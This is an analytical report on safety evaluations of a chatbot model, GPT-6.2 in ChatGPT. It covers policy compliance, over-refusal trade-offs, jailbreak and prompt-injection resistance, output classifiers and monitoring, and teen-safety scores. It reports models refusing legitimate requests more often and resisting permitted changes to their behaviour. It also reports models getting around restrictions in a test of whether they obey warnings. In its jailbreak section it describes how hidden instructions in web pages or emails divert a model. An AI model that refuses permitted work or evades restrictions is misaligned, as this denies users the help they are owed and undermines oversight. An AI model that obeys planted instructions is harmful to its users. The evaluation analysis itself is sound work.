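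Small changes in reliability have a large effect on tasks with many requirements. Suppose every prompt has eight requirements, the model meets each one independently, and a single miss fails the whole answer. A model that meets each requirement 94.3% of the time would pass about 62.5% of prompts (0.943⁸ ≈ 0.625), and one that meets each 97% of the time would pass about 78%. Under these hypothetical assumptions, the rise from 62.5% to 78.1% would come from meeting fewer than three more requirements per hundred. Users would hardly notice the change when giving one or two instructions at a time, but would notice it often when writing long, detailed prompts.

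Shopping is one of OpenAI's examples of web research. According to 新浪网, GPT-6.2 in Chat is better at comparing products or services and can narrow the results by conditions such as price and location. For example, someone might ask for a bicycle shop within two miles that will service a bike for less than $80, and the model would have to check each shop's price and address. If the user seems interested in a particular product's price, the model can also offer to send an alert when it falls.

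Each step can go wrong, and some errors are hard to see. Users can spot a shop that is too expensive if the answer lists its price, but they have no reason to suspect a mistake when the model wrongly leaves out a suitable one. Even at the highest thinking setting, GPT-6.2 in Chat scored more than 35 points below perfect in web research. It is still sensible to check the main options directly before an expensive purchase.

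### Factual errors

The results on factual accuracy are weaker. According to press summaries of OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6.2 in Chat made fewer errors than GPT-6 on questions where users had flagged mistakes, but about as many on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. In August, OpenAI had reported a large fall in errors on questions in those three fields.

The improvement on flagged questions may partly reflect how those questions are chosen. Users flag an answer because an existing model got it wrong, so the test concentrates on the weak points of earlier models. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with 60 of those mistakes in common. If the test contains only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model fails all of them and the second fails 60. The second model then appears to make 40% fewer errors,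 although the two are equally accurate on the full set of questions.

This effect would be weaker if users had flagged answers from several older models, because GPT-6 would then be at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI may also have fixed real problems users complained about, which would be worthwhile even if the average error rate stayed the same. OpenAI already separated the two kinds of test in its October system card, with one section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and another on cases flagged by users. The separate results show that the November improvement was limited to one kind of question.

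The image and factuality results are compatible. If a subscriber photographs a medicine box and asks about the dose, GPT-6.2 in Chat is more likely than its predecessor to read the name and strength correctly. But whether the medicine is safe to take with another drug is a medical question, and OpenAI found no clear improvement on difficult medical questions.

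## Compliance with safety policies in sensitive conversations

According to press summaries of OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 in Chat followed OpenAI's safety policies in between 91% and 94% of its responses to challenging conversations, compared with between 77% and 80% for GPT-6 in Chat.

GPT-6 broke the safety policies in 20–23% of responses, and GPT-6.2 did so in 6–9%. Comparing the high ends of these ranges gives a 61% reduction in failures, and comparing the low ends gives 70%. If the ends do not correspond, the reduction could be anywhere from 55% to 74%.

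The 14-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. By the earlier formula, a gain of that size is significant on a test with about 50 separate conversations, and OpenAI's tests probably contain far more than that in total. It is harder to tell how much of the gain is a recovery from a weak October model and how much comes from refusing more requests.

### What the tests cover

OpenAI's August card lists eight subjects in its main test for adults: violent crime, nonviolent crime, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. Mental health and emotional reliance have separate tests that use simulated users.

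OpenAI introduced the main test because its models had scored close to full marks on an older one, which left little room to show progress. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes the newer test as covering several languages and using conversations with many messages. Earlier messages can change which answers are safe. For example, a user might ask how long a common painkiller takes to work. The question is harmless by itself, but not if the user wrote ten messages earlier that they wanted to die.

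The model that grades the replies can also make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on a test that used the same policy graders, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

Random mistakes of this kind would make the November gain look smaller than it was. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of acceptable replies from both models, the true number of failures per 100 would be about 18–21 for GPT-6 and 3–6 for GPT-6.2, a fall of 70–82%. Consistent mistakes would be more misleading, because GPT-6.2 could score higher just by using a kind of wording that the grader wrongly passes.

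### Differences between subjects

Press accounts of the November results give one range for each model, with no breakdown by subject. The scores that OpenAI published in August show how much an overall figure can hide:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (original) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
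| Nonviolent crime | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Simple average | 0.864 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.922 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 0.765 on gore to 0.997 on nonviolent crime, a spread of 23 points. The November ranges are only three points wide, so they are unlikely to run from each model's worst subject to its best. They more likely come from overall scores at several thinking settings or on several sets of conversations. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reports that subscribers can choose between an Instant mode and several levels of thinking, depending on their plan. In August, OpenAI ran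 its safety tests only at the lowest setting. If the November ranges cover the different settings, extra thinking changes compliance by at most three points, far less than the difference between the two models.

A subject could also have gotten worse despite the overall gain of 14 points. With eight equally weighted subjects, one could fall by 10 points if the other seven rose by about 17 each.

Some of the tests for single subjects appear to be small. All six extremism scores in the August card, including those for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Luna, are consistent with a test of 53 conversations (or a multiple of 53). If there were 53, each failure would lower the score by 1.9 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score would come from only two conversations. That may be why OpenAI considered it comparable to the June model. Even a 14-point gain would barely be statistically significant on a test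 of that size.

### Was GPT-6 an unusually weak baseline?

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92% across the eight subjects in August. GPT-6 then scored 77–80%, and GPT-6.2 scored 91–94%. On these figures alone, GPT-6 appears to have been much worse than the model it replaced, and the November update appears only to have restored the earlier standard.

OpenAI has made a gain of about this size before by updating a chat model within the same generation. The simple average was 90% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 86% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and the May update then raised it to 94%. That cut the failure rate by 58%, almost as much as the reported fall in November. The drop in GPT-6 Luna's teen-safety scores also shows that the October models did worse on at least some subjects.

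But a drop from 92% to 77–80% would be much larger than the earlier dips. The average fell by about four points between GPT-5.3 Instant and the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and by two points between June and August. OpenAI revises its tests between cards to focus on cases that its existing models handle badly, and in November the existing chat model was GPT-6. A harder test therefore probably explains a good part of the apparent fall.

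If OpenAI made the test harder by choosing conversations that were difficult for all its models, the test would be fair to both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 would probably also be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. If it instead chose conversations in which GPT-6 had failed, GPT-6.2 would have the same kind of advantage as on the factual errors flagged by users.

OpenAI could narrow this down by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the November test. A score near 78% would show that the test had become harder for other models too. A score near 92% would mean that either GPT-6 was weaker or the test concentrated on mistakes particular to GPT-6.

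### Mental health and simulated users

OpenAI began publishing separate results on mental health in October 2025, after updating ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, and the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI created separate sets of tests for that update on mental health and on emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

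That reduction and the November one come from different tests and compare different models, and some scores got worse in between. They therefore can't be combined to show that failures have fallen by about nine-tenths since 2025.

OpenAI later added its tests with simulated users to find problems that emerge only in long exchanges. These are the scores in the August card:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (original) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
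|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The June update greatly improved the self-harm score, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than half of that gain in August. This decline did not appear on the main test, where Sol scored 0.934 on self-harm and the June model scored 0.937. The main test grades one reply to a prepared conversation, so it may not show whether a model becomes less careful as a user persists. The November gain on challenging conversations is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in long exchanges about self-harm.

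These tests score each message separately, so the drop on self-harm from 0.967 to 0.901 could affect many conversations. If each conversation had ten replies and violations occurred independently, the share of conversations with at least one violation would rise from about 29% to about 65%. Both shares would be much lower if the violations were concentrated in a few conversations.

The share of messages that failed on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% in June to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not count this as a significant change. Messages in the same conversation tend to be similar, so a few bad conversations can produce most of the failures.

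By October OpenAI had added another test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI lists it in the health part of the October card, next to HealthBench, rather than with the tests of disallowed content. HealthBench gives credit for useful things in an answer, so a flat refusal would score badly. If MentalHealthBench works the same way, it could detect replies that break no rule but leave a person in crisis without help. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that this failure to help was the main weakness in ChatGPT's replies to teenagers.

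The August results show why both kinds of test are necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 out of 100 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, up from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. But its compliance with safety policies fell in conversations with simulated users about self-harm.

### Sensitive images

OpenAI also tests how the model replies when a user sends text and an image that together ask for something the policy forbids. The August card covers four subjects:

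| Subject of the image test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Extremism | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.930 |
| Self-harm | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.994 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant. It reported a minor decline on extremism for Luna, with low statistical significance. All four of Sol's scores were lower than in June, though. If each score had independently been equally likely to go up or down, all four would fall only one time in sixteen, so a small real decline is plausible.

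These tests became more important in November because GPT-6.2 in Chat is much better at reading photos. Someone might photograph several packets of medicine and ask about taking them all at once. A model that reads the labels correctly is more likely to notice that the combination is dangerous, but it could also give a more precise harmful answer if it failed to recognise that the user was at risk. Therefore, neither the 24-point gain in image understanding nor a compliance score based on text alone can show whether the model became safer with images.

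### More refusals of legitimate requests

The higher compliance seems to have had drawbacks. Schock reports, citing the system card, that GPT-6.2 in Chat refuses legitimate requests somewhat more often and keeps more closely to OpenAI's default behaviour, even when users are allowed to change it. The article gives no figures for either effect. Schock wrote it with AI tools after a report by the German news site heise online, so it is only modest evidence of what the card contains.

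Many legitimate requests involve sensitive subjects. A novelist may need help with a scene about a suicide, a parent may want to know what a slang term for a drug means, and a history student may ask why extremist propaganda was persuasive. Older safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this works for openly malicious requests but is unreliable when the intent is unclear, and is especially unsuitable when a general answer would be safe but a detailed one could help someone do harm.

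A safe completion could explain the propaganda's techniques to the student without producing a polished new leaflet. But a flat refusal counts equally toward the compliance score, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

#### How much of the gain could refusals explain?

If GPT-6.2 were simply GPT-6 with extra refusals made at random, it would have to refuse 61–70% of all test prompts to reduce failures as much as OpenAI reports. Users would notice that immediately, and it would not fit the description "somewhat more often". About 14 extra refusals per 100 test prompts would be enough if the model refused exactly the prompts that GPT-6 answered badly, and legitimate requests would not be affected.

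The truth is probably between these extremes. Imagine that the model estimates how risky each request is and refuses anything above a cutoff. A lower cutoff stops more forbidden answers but also blocks more permitted ones. Assume that the estimates for permitted and forbidden requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Assume also that GPT-6 wrongly refused 5% of permitted requests and failed on 21.5% of forbidden ones, the middle of its reported range. Lowering the cutoff would then have these effects:

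| Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests answered badly | Share of the 14-point gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (starting point) | 21.5% | 0% |
| 6% | 19.0% | 18% |
| 7% | 16.9% | 33% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 65% |
| 16% | 7.5% | 100% |

In this example, refusals could explain the whole gain only if wrongful refusals more than tripled. A rise to 6% or 7% fits Schock's description better and would explain about a fifth to a third of the gain. The rest would have to come from the model getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart or at writing safe answers.

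The result depends heavily on how often GPT-6 wrongly refused permitted requests. If it refused only 1% of them, a rise to just under 5% could explain the entire gain, and OpenAI might reasonably call that a small increase. Interpreting the compliance scores therefore requires the wrongful-refusal rates for both models. The calculation also fits emotional reliance less well than some other subjects, because failures there are often a matter of tone, such as encouraging the user to depend on ChatGPT, and refusing more requests would not necessarily prevent them.

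Even a small rise in wrongful refusals can affect many people, because legitimate requests are far more common than forbidden ones. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects are forbidden. If wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 6%, the model refuses 990 more legitimate requests. If failures on the forbidden requests fall from 21.5% to 7.5%, it gives 140 fewer harmful answers. That is about seven extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. This may be a good trade for instructions on self-harm, since a novelist can rephrase a request and an injury may be permanent, but it is a worse trade for mildly gory fiction.

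#### Keeping to the defaults

The second drawback affects users who want to change ChatGPT's behavior in ways OpenAI permits. For example, someone rehearsing a difficult conversation with a relative might ask the chatbot to be blunt and leave out reassurance. If the model keeps adding it, it breaks no safety rule but is less useful.

A model that stays close to its default behavior could comply with safety policies more often in long conversations. A user may begin with a permitted change, such as a harsher tone or a fictional role, and then push it further until the answers break the policy. A model that resists the permitted change is less likely to end up breaking the policy, but it also frustrates users who wanted only that change.

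This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's emphasis on detailed instructions when it promoted the update, which Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) also reports. The reported gain in following instructions could still be real. A request for a vegetarian menu with no repeated dishes does not conflict with any of OpenAI's defaults, and a test made up of such requests would not detect a model that failed to change its tone when asked. Subscribers may find that GPT-6.2 in Chat is better at following instructions about a task but less likely to change how it behaves on request.

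## Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

OpenAI runs separate tests of how its models handle deliberate attempts to defeat their rules. It distinguishes two main kinds of attack by who supplies the hostile instruction. In a jailbreak, the user supplies it. For example, a user might repeatedly try to get ChatGPT to swear after it has declined. In a prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the model reads. For example, a user might ask how to make soup, and a recipe page the model reads might contain hidden text telling any AI system to recommend the site's own olive oil.

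A user who attempts a jailbreak wants an answer the model is supposed to refuse, and that answer could harm the user or others. Prompt injection usually harms the user, who may never find out why the answer was wrong.

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly than this report does. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "direct" prompt injection means a user's attempt to override instructions that rank above the user's own, such as a shop's order to its chatbot to discuss only deliveries. OpenAI calls injection through hidden instructions "indirect", and this report uses "prompt injection" only for that kind.

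### Why hidden instructions matter in a chat

ChatGPT is exposed to hidden instructions because it searches the web, opens files and connects to other services, where it can read text its user didn't write. On October 27, for instance, OpenAI let users on every plan connect iCloud Mail and Calendar, so that ChatGPT can search their email and update calendar events. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send a message that ChatGPT may read.

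The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the model can access. If the model can only search the web, an injection can distort an answer. If it can also read private email or change a calendar, an injection could expose personal information or move an appointment. OpenAI tuned GPT-6.2 in Chat for requests that need web research, so it will probably read more pages written by strangers. It also reads small text in photos better, and someone could put instructions for it in that text.

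### How OpenAI tests resistance

OpenAI tests resistance to single-message jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models, including an automated attacker called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refuses to give unsafe help.

These prompts favour newer models, as did the factual questions that users had flagged, and OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. A new model may also score well because it trained on similar attacks, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. OpenAI reports that on its cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The way OpenAI built the test may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so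 wide.

In the multi-turn tests, the attacker adapts its approach to the model's replies. OpenAI scores the replies by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so a harmless answer counts as a success even if it is not a refusal. The attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

That is a much stricter standard than an average. If a model resists each attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would withstand ten attempts about 90% of the time, but 100 attempts only 37% of the time. To withstand 100 attempts 90% of the time, it would have to resist each one about 99.9% of the time. A small improvement per attempt can therefore look very large when many attempts are allowed, and a model with an excellent average can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

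An outside test shows how misleading results from single messages can be. The networking company Cisco tested several companies' models both ways, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these shares of successful attacks:

| Model | Attacks in one message | Attacks over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
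| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 34.2% | 88.3% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-best result of these six on single messages and the fourth-best in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was among the worst on single messages and the best in longer conversations. These models are much older than GPT-6.2, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would do. But they are a good reason to look for the multi-turn result whenever a company advertises resistance to jailbreaks.

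OpenAI measures resistance to prompt injection with automated tests that place malicious instructions in outside content to divert the model from the user's request. These tests also come from its work with GPT-Red, which leaves it unclear how much the attacks adapt to the model being tested. OpenAI averages the results over individual queries, so a score of 97% here cannot be compared with 97% against a jailbreaker who has many attempts.

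OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests, one on connected services and one on search and function calls (a model's requests to other software), because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. The jailbreak scores, like the compliance scores, are for the model without ChatGPT's outer filters.

### The October results for GPT-6 in Chat

GPT-6 in Chat resisted persistent jailbreak attempts better than its predecessor. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports from the October card that both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget in the multi-turn test. The consistency is encouraging, but the results at different budgets are not independent confirmations, because a model that withstands 100 attempts has also withstood the first ten.

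The scores on the other two tests were:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Successful attacks, Sol | Successful attacks, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tries to override higher-ranking instructions | 99.99% | 99.79% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 480 |
| Hidden instructions in outside content | 97.13% | 95.80% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 24 |

Hidden instructions were clearly the bigger weakness. An attacker who wrote 1,000 injections as good as those in the test could expect about 29 to work against Sol and 42 against Luna. OpenAI's attacker is presumably more skilled than most people who hide instructions in web pages, so the success rate on ordinary pages should be lower, but an attacker can easily put the same text on many pages.

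By the earlier formula, the difference between Sol and Luna on hidden instructions would be statistically significant if OpenAI tested each model with about 1,500 separate attacks. The gain over GPT-5.6 is harder to establish. In September, OpenAI reported that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The lower figure appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that is right and the test stayed the same, GPT-6 Sol in Chat scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that would be significant with about 3,000 separate attacks on each model. Astra's 99.79% does not apply to either chat model.

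鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 on biology and chemistry prompts about severe threats, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On "dual-use" prompts, where the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses, the score rose from 0.945 to 0.971. Gains of that size are significant on tests with roughly 360 and 460 prompts. In cybersecurity, the GPT-6 models' safety scores were about the same as those of GPT-5.6.

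A model that has learned to distrust instructions in files may also ignore genuine ones, such as a colleague's note not to edit a document. A score that counts only successful attacks would not measure this problem. In a separate October test of whether models obey warnings, GPT-6 Sol got around a restriction in 28% of cases at the highest thinking setting, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's rate fell further, from 27% to 15.9%. OpenAI noted that the models sometimes mistook the obstacles in such tests for prompt injections.

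### The setback in GPT-6.2 Sol

Jailbreak resistance got worse in GPT-6.2 before OpenAI tuned the model for conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a detailed commentary on the November 17 system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, praises OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly and says that the change partly mitigated it. So some of the loss apparently remained in the version released for Work, Codex and developers.

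Making a model refuse more readily can stop an attack that depends on a borderline request, but it does not help the model recognise a trick. OpenAI made this change for high-risk requests, but it may have contributed to the chat version's extra refusals if that version inherited it.

The setback matters more because the model is more capable. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous abilities. In October, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 in Chat only High for cybersecurity. Sol did not reach High for AI self-improvement, although GPT-6.2 Astra did.

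When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, it said that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who jailbroke a model in the Chat tab would have fewer tools than in Codex, and would more likely get explanations or code than a finished attack. The rating also belongs to the November 17 version. But further training for conversation probably did not remove much of that version's technical knowledge, so a jailbreak of the chat version could still be serious.

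The card's alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he argues that a model with the same score as before is falling behind. The argument is even stronger for jailbreaks, because attackers keep improving and share what works, and a successful jailbreak can do more harm as models become more capable.

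### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 in Chat

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 in Chat resists attacks better than GPT-6 in Chat. This is consistent with the setback a week earlier, because OpenAI trained the model further in between and the two statements may use different baselines. Most comparisons in the opening summary of the November 17 card are with GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most robust model when it came out in September. GPT-6.2 Sol could be easier to jailbreak than Astra but still harder than GPT-6 Sol in Chat.

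A general claim of better resistance could rest on any of the tests, but some leave more room for improvement than others. GPT-6 Sol already scored 99.99% against users trying to override higher-ranking instructions, so no successor could show a meaningful gain on that test. It failed 2.87% of the time on hidden instructions. If GPT-6.2 in Chat halved that rate, about 800 separate attacks on each model would be enough to make the difference statistically significant. For jailbreaks, the most useful evidence would be the multi-turn result at a high attack budget, because that test most closely matches what a determined user does.

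A model may become much better at handling a distressed user's ambiguous question without becoming harder to trick, so the gain in policy compliance cannot replace the results of jailbreak and prompt injection tests.

### Safeguards outside the model

Even if a jailbreak succeeds in OpenAI's tests, a ChatGPT user might not see the harmful answer. OpenAI combines the refusals it trains into a model with classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content, and with checks for misuse after a conversation ends. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect cyberattacks from the model's internal activity rather than only its words. It also treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly, as it describes for Astra.

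These layers apply at least partly to the Chat tab. 鲍 reports that OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for GPT-6 in Chat because the capability ratings were the same. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The day after releasing them, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among its protections. It would be surprising if OpenAI left these protections out of a chat product based on the same model, but the commitment in the November 17 card covers only the versions released that day.

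As a further protection, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools. In October, this monitoring probably covered tool use in the Chat tab's Pro thinking option, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, but not in the everyday levels, which used GPT-6 Sol.

Extra layers of defense can greatly reduce successful jailbreaks. If a classifier caught nine in ten of the harmful answers the model produced, attackers would succeed a tenth as often. The benefit would be smaller if wording that got past the model also tended to get past the classifier.

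Filters are probably less effective against prompt injection. Instructions for making a weapon look dangerous no matter who asks for them, but an olive oil recommendation or a changed appointment looks normal unless the filter can compare it with what the user wanted. The risk from these attacks depends more on the model itself and on how many accounts the user has connected to it.

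## Teen-safety results in November and who benefits from them

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 in Chat did significantly better than GPT-6 in Chat on the company's tests for users under 18. According to press summaries of the announcement, the largest gains were in emotional reliance, disordered eating, age-restricted goods and services, and dangerous activities. The summaries don't include scores for these categories, so readers can only estimate the size of each gain from earlier results.

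The four areas fall into three of the six test categories, because OpenAI's August card groups age-restricted goods with dangerous activities. Scores for the other three categories, sexual content, self-harm and gore, may have improved by less, stayed level or fallen. The gains OpenAI mentions are an incomplete guide to the results. In August, OpenAI singled out age-restricted goods and sexual content, although the score on sexual content had risen by less than one point since June and the score on eating disorders had risen by 17 points.

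### How large the gains could be

GPT-5.6 Sol's August scores show how much room each category had left:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Most a later model could add, in points | Among the largest gains in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.808 | 19.2 | Yes |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.865 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Gore | 0.872 | 12.8 | No |
| Emotional reliance | 0.921 | 7.9 | Yes |
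| Sexual content | 0.971 | 2.9 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 1.3 | No |

Eating disorders and age-restricted goods had the most room for improvement, so a better model could easily make large gains there. The gain on emotional reliance is more surprising, because if GPT-6 Sol had kept the August score, its successor could have gained at most 7.9 points, less than was possible on gore. GPT-6 Sol therefore probably scored lower on emotional reliance in October, as GPT-6 Luna did.

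Sexual content is not on the list, even though Luna's score in that category fell eight points in October. Sol's score may have fallen less, leaving less to regain, or it may have fallen just as far, with GPT-6.2 recovering only part of the loss.

OpenAI may be using "significantly" in the statistical sense or to mean "a lot". The tests look large enough for the statistical sense. Each score is a whole number of passes divided by the number of graded answers, and the emotional-reliance scores in the August card are all possible only if each model gave at least 302 answers. The eating-disorder scores require at least 334. If every answer came from a separate conversation, a gain of five or six points would be statistically significant on tests of that size.

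### Recovery or new progress

If the tests had stayed the same, any November gain up to GPT-5.6 Sol's August score would be recovery, and any gain above that score would be new. On emotional reliance, at most 7.9 points could be new, so at least 7.1 points of a 15-point gain would be recovery. On eating disorders, a 15-point gain could be entirely new, because it would take a model from 0.808 to 0.958.

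Press coverage reported a significant fall in GPT-6 Luna's October score. On a test with 302 separate conversations, a fall from 0.927 is significant only if it is nearly five points or more, so Luna probably scored about 0.88 or lower. If Sol's score fell as far, roughly the first five points of its November gain only restored the level subscribers had in the summer.

The longer record also makes new progress more plausible on eating disorders than on emotional reliance. Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored between 0.635 and 0.657 on eating disorders, and then both GPT-5.6 models reached about 0.81. OpenAI had trained those models with extra teen-safety data, so targeted training seems to improve the score. On emotional reliance, however, both GPT-5.6 models scored below the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had the highest score in the August card, 0.944.

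But the tests may well have changed since August, in which case the November results can't be compared with August's. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, between the October and November cards. If the grader now applies different rules, a reply that passed in October could fail in November. GPT-6's low scores on the tests for adults also suggest that OpenAI had added harder conversations to those tests, and it may have done the same to the tests for teenagers. The November results can still show that GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6, because both models were given the same test, but not whether it protects teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

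If GPT-6 Sol has the same teen scores in the October and November cards, the tests probably stayed the same and the August figures are usable, but they are not usable if the scores differ.

### What passing and failing replies look like

*Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out the four commitments on which OpenAI bases its rules for teenagers. The model should put safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults, and set clear expectations. The examples below are invented to fit these rules.

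#### Emotional reliance

A 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has stopped having lunch with her friends because it understands her better. She asks whether it missed her over the weekend.

A failing reply would tell her that ChatGPT had missed her, or agree that her friends will never understand her as well as it does. A passing reply would explain that ChatGPT is software and does not miss people. It would also take her loneliness seriously and might suggest having lunch with the friend she finds easiest to talk to.

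Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the Youth AI Safety Institute found the teen version using language that invited teenagers to stay in the chat even during a crisis. An offer to keep talking can be kind if it comes with advice to call a parent, but it is a problem if it is the only support given. OpenAI's grader could pass both replies, so a higher score does not guarantee that such invitations have become less common.

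#### Disordered eating

A 14-year-old swimmer writes that he has been skipping meals to lose weight before a competition and asks how to hide it from his parents.

A failing reply would suggest excuses, help him eat even less or praise his discipline. OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the higher-risk areas, so a reply that helps him hide the problem should fail even if it gives no dieting advice. A passing reply would decline to help him hide it, explain that eating too little can harm his health and his swimming, and encourage him to tell a parent, his coach or a doctor.

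The same boy might ask what to have for breakfast before a morning race, and ChatGPT should answer. A model that had become overcautious about any mention of food and sport might refuse, and its compliance score would not fall. This is a reasonable worry given GPT-6.2's reported rise in refusals, and more so for age-restricted goods, where refusing is often the right answer. If a 16-year-old asks how to buy vapes without showing ID, a blunt refusal passes, so a more cautious model will score better almost automatically.

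### Teenagers on free plans

The teenagers who benefit from the November rollout are mostly Plus and Pro subscribers, because organisations buy the Business and Enterprise plans. Teenagers on Free and Go stayed on GPT-6 Luna.

Luna may have improved since early October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna system card for an update on October 29, the same day OpenAI revised the Model Spec. The timing makes it plausible that the update changed how Luna treats teenagers, but the addendum could also concern another product or a different ability.

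The gap between the plans is most worrying for emotional reliance. Luna's score in that category fell in October, and teenagers on the Free plan can now chat for as long as they like. Before August, free users who reached the text chat limit had to wait for it to reset (Help Net Security, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, 2026). Removing the limit is an improvement for most people, but the limit also forced a lonely 14-year-old to pause. Break reminders now have to serve that purpose, and they were very rare in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

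The overall benefit to teenagers depends heavily on how their use divides between free and paid plans, and OpenAI does not appear to have published those figures. Suppose GPT-6.2 in Chat passes 15 more of every 100 difficult conversations with teenagers. The average pass rate for all teenagers would then rise by 1.5 points if 10% of such conversations take place on paid plans, and by 6 points if 40% do.

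### Teenagers whom ChatGPT takes for adults

ChatGPT applies the teen rules only to users who OpenAI believes may be under 18, so a teenager needs more than a subscription to get the full benefit. If age prediction misses a 16-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old, that user gets GPT-6.2 with the adult rules.

That teenager still benefits somewhat, because GPT-6.2 follows the adult rules more often than GPT-6 did, and those rules also forbid, for example, help with self-harm. But the adult rules are looser on alcohol and sexual content, and the teenager doesn't get the extra filters or break reminders.

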